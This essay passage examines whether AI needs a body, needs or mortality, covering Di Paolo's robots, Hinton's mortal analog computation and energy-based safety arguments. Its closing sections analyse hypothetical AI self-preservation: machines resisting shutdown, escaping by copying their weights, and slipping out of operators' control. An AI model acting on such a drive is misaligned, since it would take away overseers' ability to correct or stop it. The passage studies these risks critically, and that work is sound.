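Engineers have built simpler systems with some of these features. Froese and Ziemke describe Ezequiel Di Paolo's simulated robot, which had to approach a series of lights. He used artificial evolution to select controllers that did this while keeping each artificial neuron's firing rate within a set range. Whenever a neuron fired too much or too little, a built-in rule changed its incoming connections until the rate returned to the range.

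Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors, which made the robots avoid the lights. This pushed their neurons out of range, so the connections began to change. Only some of the robots eventually went back to approaching lights, but they did so without any earlier exposure to swapped sensors. The same mechanism also compensated for other disruptions. However, the link between neurons staying in range and good behaviour was arbitrary, because a neuron could return to its proper range while the robot went on avoiding the light.

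In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) later tested the idea on a standard task, reading handwritten digits. They built a neural network in which the digits could raise or lower the network's own learning rate, the amount it changes after each example, so what it read could help or harm its ability to learn. They also changed which labels went with which images over time. Their network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. It also did better when the speed of change itself varied.

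This result is real, but its importance for the theory is uncertain. A fixed learning rate is a compromise, since a network that changes quickly forgets useful things and one that changes slowly keeps using old labels. The benefit might come simply from having a flexible rate, which an engineer can provide without invoking needs. The task, sorting small pictures into ten classes, is also very far from general ability, and the network's vulnerability is a number in a program that the researchers can reset.

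EcoBot-II, by contrast, has a body, and it runs on microbes in onboard fuel cells that turn unrefined biological material into electricity. Froese and Ziemke think that even if it could gather enough food to keep going, it would have much in common with a robot that looks for a wall socket, because EcoBot-II would survive if the microbes starved. They see something more lifelike in the robot and microbes taken together, since the robot's foraging would feed the microbes that power it.

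### The engine block and the coconut

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, make a bolder claim, that no algorithm can ever have general intelligence. Their argument depends on affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles that a situation presents to an agent with goals:

1. General intelligence includes finding new affordances, as someone does who plugs a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some tape.
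2. Nobody can list every use of an object in advance. An engine block can drive a car, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack a coconut on one of its corners, and none of these uses follows from another.
3. An algorithm can only work out what follows from the categories its makers gave it, openly or by implication.
4. So it can't find a use that those categories do not already contain.
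5. Organisms can, because they have needs, and needs make some features of a situation matter. By contrast, "nothing matters to an algorithm".

They argue that a robot body would not help. A robot moving at random might discover that an engine block is hard and has sharp corners, but it would not know that this discovery brought it closer to opening a coconut.

The step from 2 to 3 is weak. People cannot list every use of an engine block either, and a program often doesn't need a list. A calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. A language model trained on text about engines, sharp corners and coconuts could suggest using an engine block's sharp corner to crack a coconut, even if no one had written that down.

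The three writers anticipate this reply and answer that a deep-learning system's categories are still implicit in its training, and that its designers choose the score it is trained to improve. But if everything a system can work out from its training counts as already given, no discovery could refute their claim. The same standard would also count against people, whose evolution and upbringing gave them many of their categories.

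Mathematics is a harder test because they chose the example themselves. They quote Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, on stumbling around dark rooms until he found the light switch, and conclude that such insights are not algorithmic. In 2026 OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes prize problem, and Anthropic's Claude did much of the work of proving the Riemann hypothesis. Neither system had a body to maintain, and failed attempts had no consequences for them.

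Their best answer is that they never denied this kind of ability. They allow for powerful AI with "quite impressive and general abilities", and deny only that it could choose its own goals. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), Jaeger likewise argues that artificial agents are not proper agents. *Naturalizing relevance realization* adds that an organism has to turn a vague problem into a well-defined one before it can apply any rule to it. This fits some evidence from AI research, where METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. But this weakness might shrink with practice, and people can supply goals in the meantime. An intelligence explosion requires machines that are good at designing better machines, whether or not they care about the result.

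Another reply is that a simulated stake may serve as well as a real one. It apparently can for performance, since Di Paolo's robot and the digit-reading network both adapted to simulated threats. It is less clear whether a simulated stake could also supply meaning. Froese and Ziemke report that researchers in their field disagree about whether a computer model of a self-producing system could itself be self-producing.

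In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) examine precariousness using a glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that crosses the grid by continually re-forming in new cells. They distinguish three kinds of fragility, which they call systemic, processual and thermodynamic, and illustrate each with the glider. Another pattern can destroy a glider without harming the computer, so in at least one sense something made of software can stop existing. A defender of real stakes could object that the programmer can always restore the glider, but being restorable doesn't rule out having something to lose, since a doctor can sometimes restart a patient's heart.

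### Computers whose knowledge dies with them

The case for mortal computation is more practical. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Hinton observed that computer scientists separate software from hardware, so the same program or weights can run on any number of machines. He calls such knowledge immortal because it can outlast any one machine. He proposed giving up this immortality to save energy and make chips cheaper to manufacture.

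In the analog chips he has in mind, a voltage represents a neuron's activity, and how easily a connection carries current represents its weight. The current through the connection is the product of the two, and currents that meet in a wire add up. A digital chip needs roughly 256 one-bit operations to multiply two 16-bit numbers. Manufacturers could also let analog chips vary slightly and have each one learn to use its own peculiarities. The weights it learned would be useless on any other chip.

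The usual training method, backpropagation, works backwards from an error to find out how much each weight contributed, and for that it needs to know exactly what the hardware computed. Hinton's alternative trains each layer of a network separately:

1. Show the network an image of a digit with the correct label, and adjust the layer's weights to make its neurons more active.
2. Show it an image with a wrong label, and adjust the weights to make them less active.
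3. Treat high activity as a sign that the image and label belong together.

The third step uses the formula

probability that the pair is real = σ(Σy² − θ)

where y is the activity of each neuron in the layer, θ is a threshold and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

On handwritten digits, a network trained this way had an error rate of 1.36% after 60 passes through the data, while backpropagation reaches about the same accuracy in 20. Hinton tested only small networks and did not build the analog chip. He expected backpropagation to remain the method of choice where power is not a problem, but thought mortal computation might be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

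In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) develop the idea into a general theory of lifelike machines. Like Dettmers, they emphasise the power needed to move data, by their estimate nearly 100 times what it takes to calculate with it. They recommend calculating inside the memory, as the brain does.

Calculating inside memory avoids fetching weights, and how much energy this saves depends on how often a chip would use each weight it fetches. If a multiplication takes 1 unit of energy and a fetch takes 100, using a weight once takes 101 units, and avoiding the fetch saves 99%. A data centre that shares each fetch among 300 users needs only about 1.33 units per multiplication, so avoiding the fetch saves 25%. The saving is therefore largest for a robot or a phone with one user. It doesn't require mortality, which comes from letting every chip be different, because a digital chip could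 calculate inside its memory and still hold weights that people can copy.

Digital machines can share what they have learned by copying their weights. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up two terabytes, which a network link of 100 gigabits a second can send in under three minutes. Mortal machines, whose weights can't be copied this way, would have to teach one another by distillation, in which a new machine learns to reproduce an old one's answers, including the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. If the old machine assigns an image of a 7 a small chance of being a 1 and almost none of being an 8, the new one learns more than it would from the label alone. But the transfer is only approximate, and every new machine needs training. If training took a month and each machine could teach only one other at a time, turning one expert into a million would take 20 months. It would take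 less time if each machine sent its answers to many others at once.

Mortal computation would therefore weaken one of the main reasons to expect an intelligence explosion, which is that a company can copy one good automated researcher a million times. Companies also have a strong reason not to adopt it, because they would give up copying, backups and the ability to combine what different copies have learned in exchange for a lower electricity bill.

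Ororbia and Friston also suggest that a limited life helps give living things a purpose. It does not obviously do the same for mortal hardware. By Jonas's standard, a chip that loses its knowledge when it breaks is still just a machine, because it can sit on a shelf for years without doing anything to preserve itself.

### Bodies and energy limits as guardrails

The safety claim has the least support. A forum essay, *Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI*, proposes that a body limits an agent in two useful ways. Its senses confine it to experiences on a scale people can understand, and its muscles and weight put a delay between wanting something and doing it. The essay describes an "Efficiency Paradox", in which engineers who reduce AI's hardware and power needs also remove the limits that might keep it safe. The essay is a self-described thought experiment and offers no experiments, case histories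 or estimates of how much safety a body would add.

Some of the reasoning for grounding AI in physical cost is doubtful. A model in a data centre already has a location, a power line and a large cooling system. It is hard to contain mainly because its operators connect it to a network and anyone who obtains the weights can copy them. Putting the same model in a robot would limit the speed of its physical movements, but it could still send emails just as fast. If Hinton is right about analog chips, models on the most efficient computers may also be the hardest to move to other hardware.

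Energy is also an unreliable safeguard, because the energy an action uses is a poor indicator of the harm it can do. Sending a forged instruction to a bank takes no more electricity than sending a birthday greeting. Operators can stop a machine by cutting its power, but only if they control the power supply everywhere the machine can run.

Mortal hardware would offer one definite safety benefit, since a system could not escape by sending its weights to another computer. But investigators could not copy the system either. After an accident they would have no identical model to test, and if training had made the system dangerous, they could not restore an earlier version.

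### A reason to stay switched on

A machine that has to preserve itself gains a reason to resist anyone who tries to turn it off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which Man and Damasio cite, that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, because a machine that is off usually can't achieve its goal. Survival is only a means for such a system, so it might accept being switched off if another machine could finish the job. Man and Damasio would make survival a goal in itself. Mortality could make the problem worse, because destroying a mortal machine would be final, whereas an ordinary model's weights stay on a disk after a shutdown.

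Science News reports that Man and Damasio do not expect a robot with feelings to threaten people, provided that it can also feel what others feel. They suggest two rules, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy", and say that an unbreakable link between the robot's feelings and other people's would make it behave ethically. The magazine calls this "a bit optimistic". People have empathy and still harm one another, and very few would agree to die for someone else's convenience. A robot that cared about its owners might also resist being switched off because it thought they needed it.

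Roli and colleagues are more willing to accept the difficulty. They write that a machine able to choose its own goals would by definition not share ours, that people might be unable to control it, and that this seems to defeat the purpose of building beneficial AI. The problem is greater for Froese and Ziemke's programme, because they want the designer to have no direct influence on the agent that emerges. Engineers can rely less on a machine's concerns to restrain it as those concerns become more its own.

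A designer could compromise by giving a machine needs that don't include staying on. The network built by Man and colleagues has a stake in the digits it reads, but it doesn't represent the possibility of being unplugged. A robot could similarly try to avoid overheating or tearing its skin without trying to avoid being switched off. Such a design might provide much of the adaptability that Man and Damasio hope for, but it would not satisfy Jonas, who thought that an organism's most basic concern is to go on existing.
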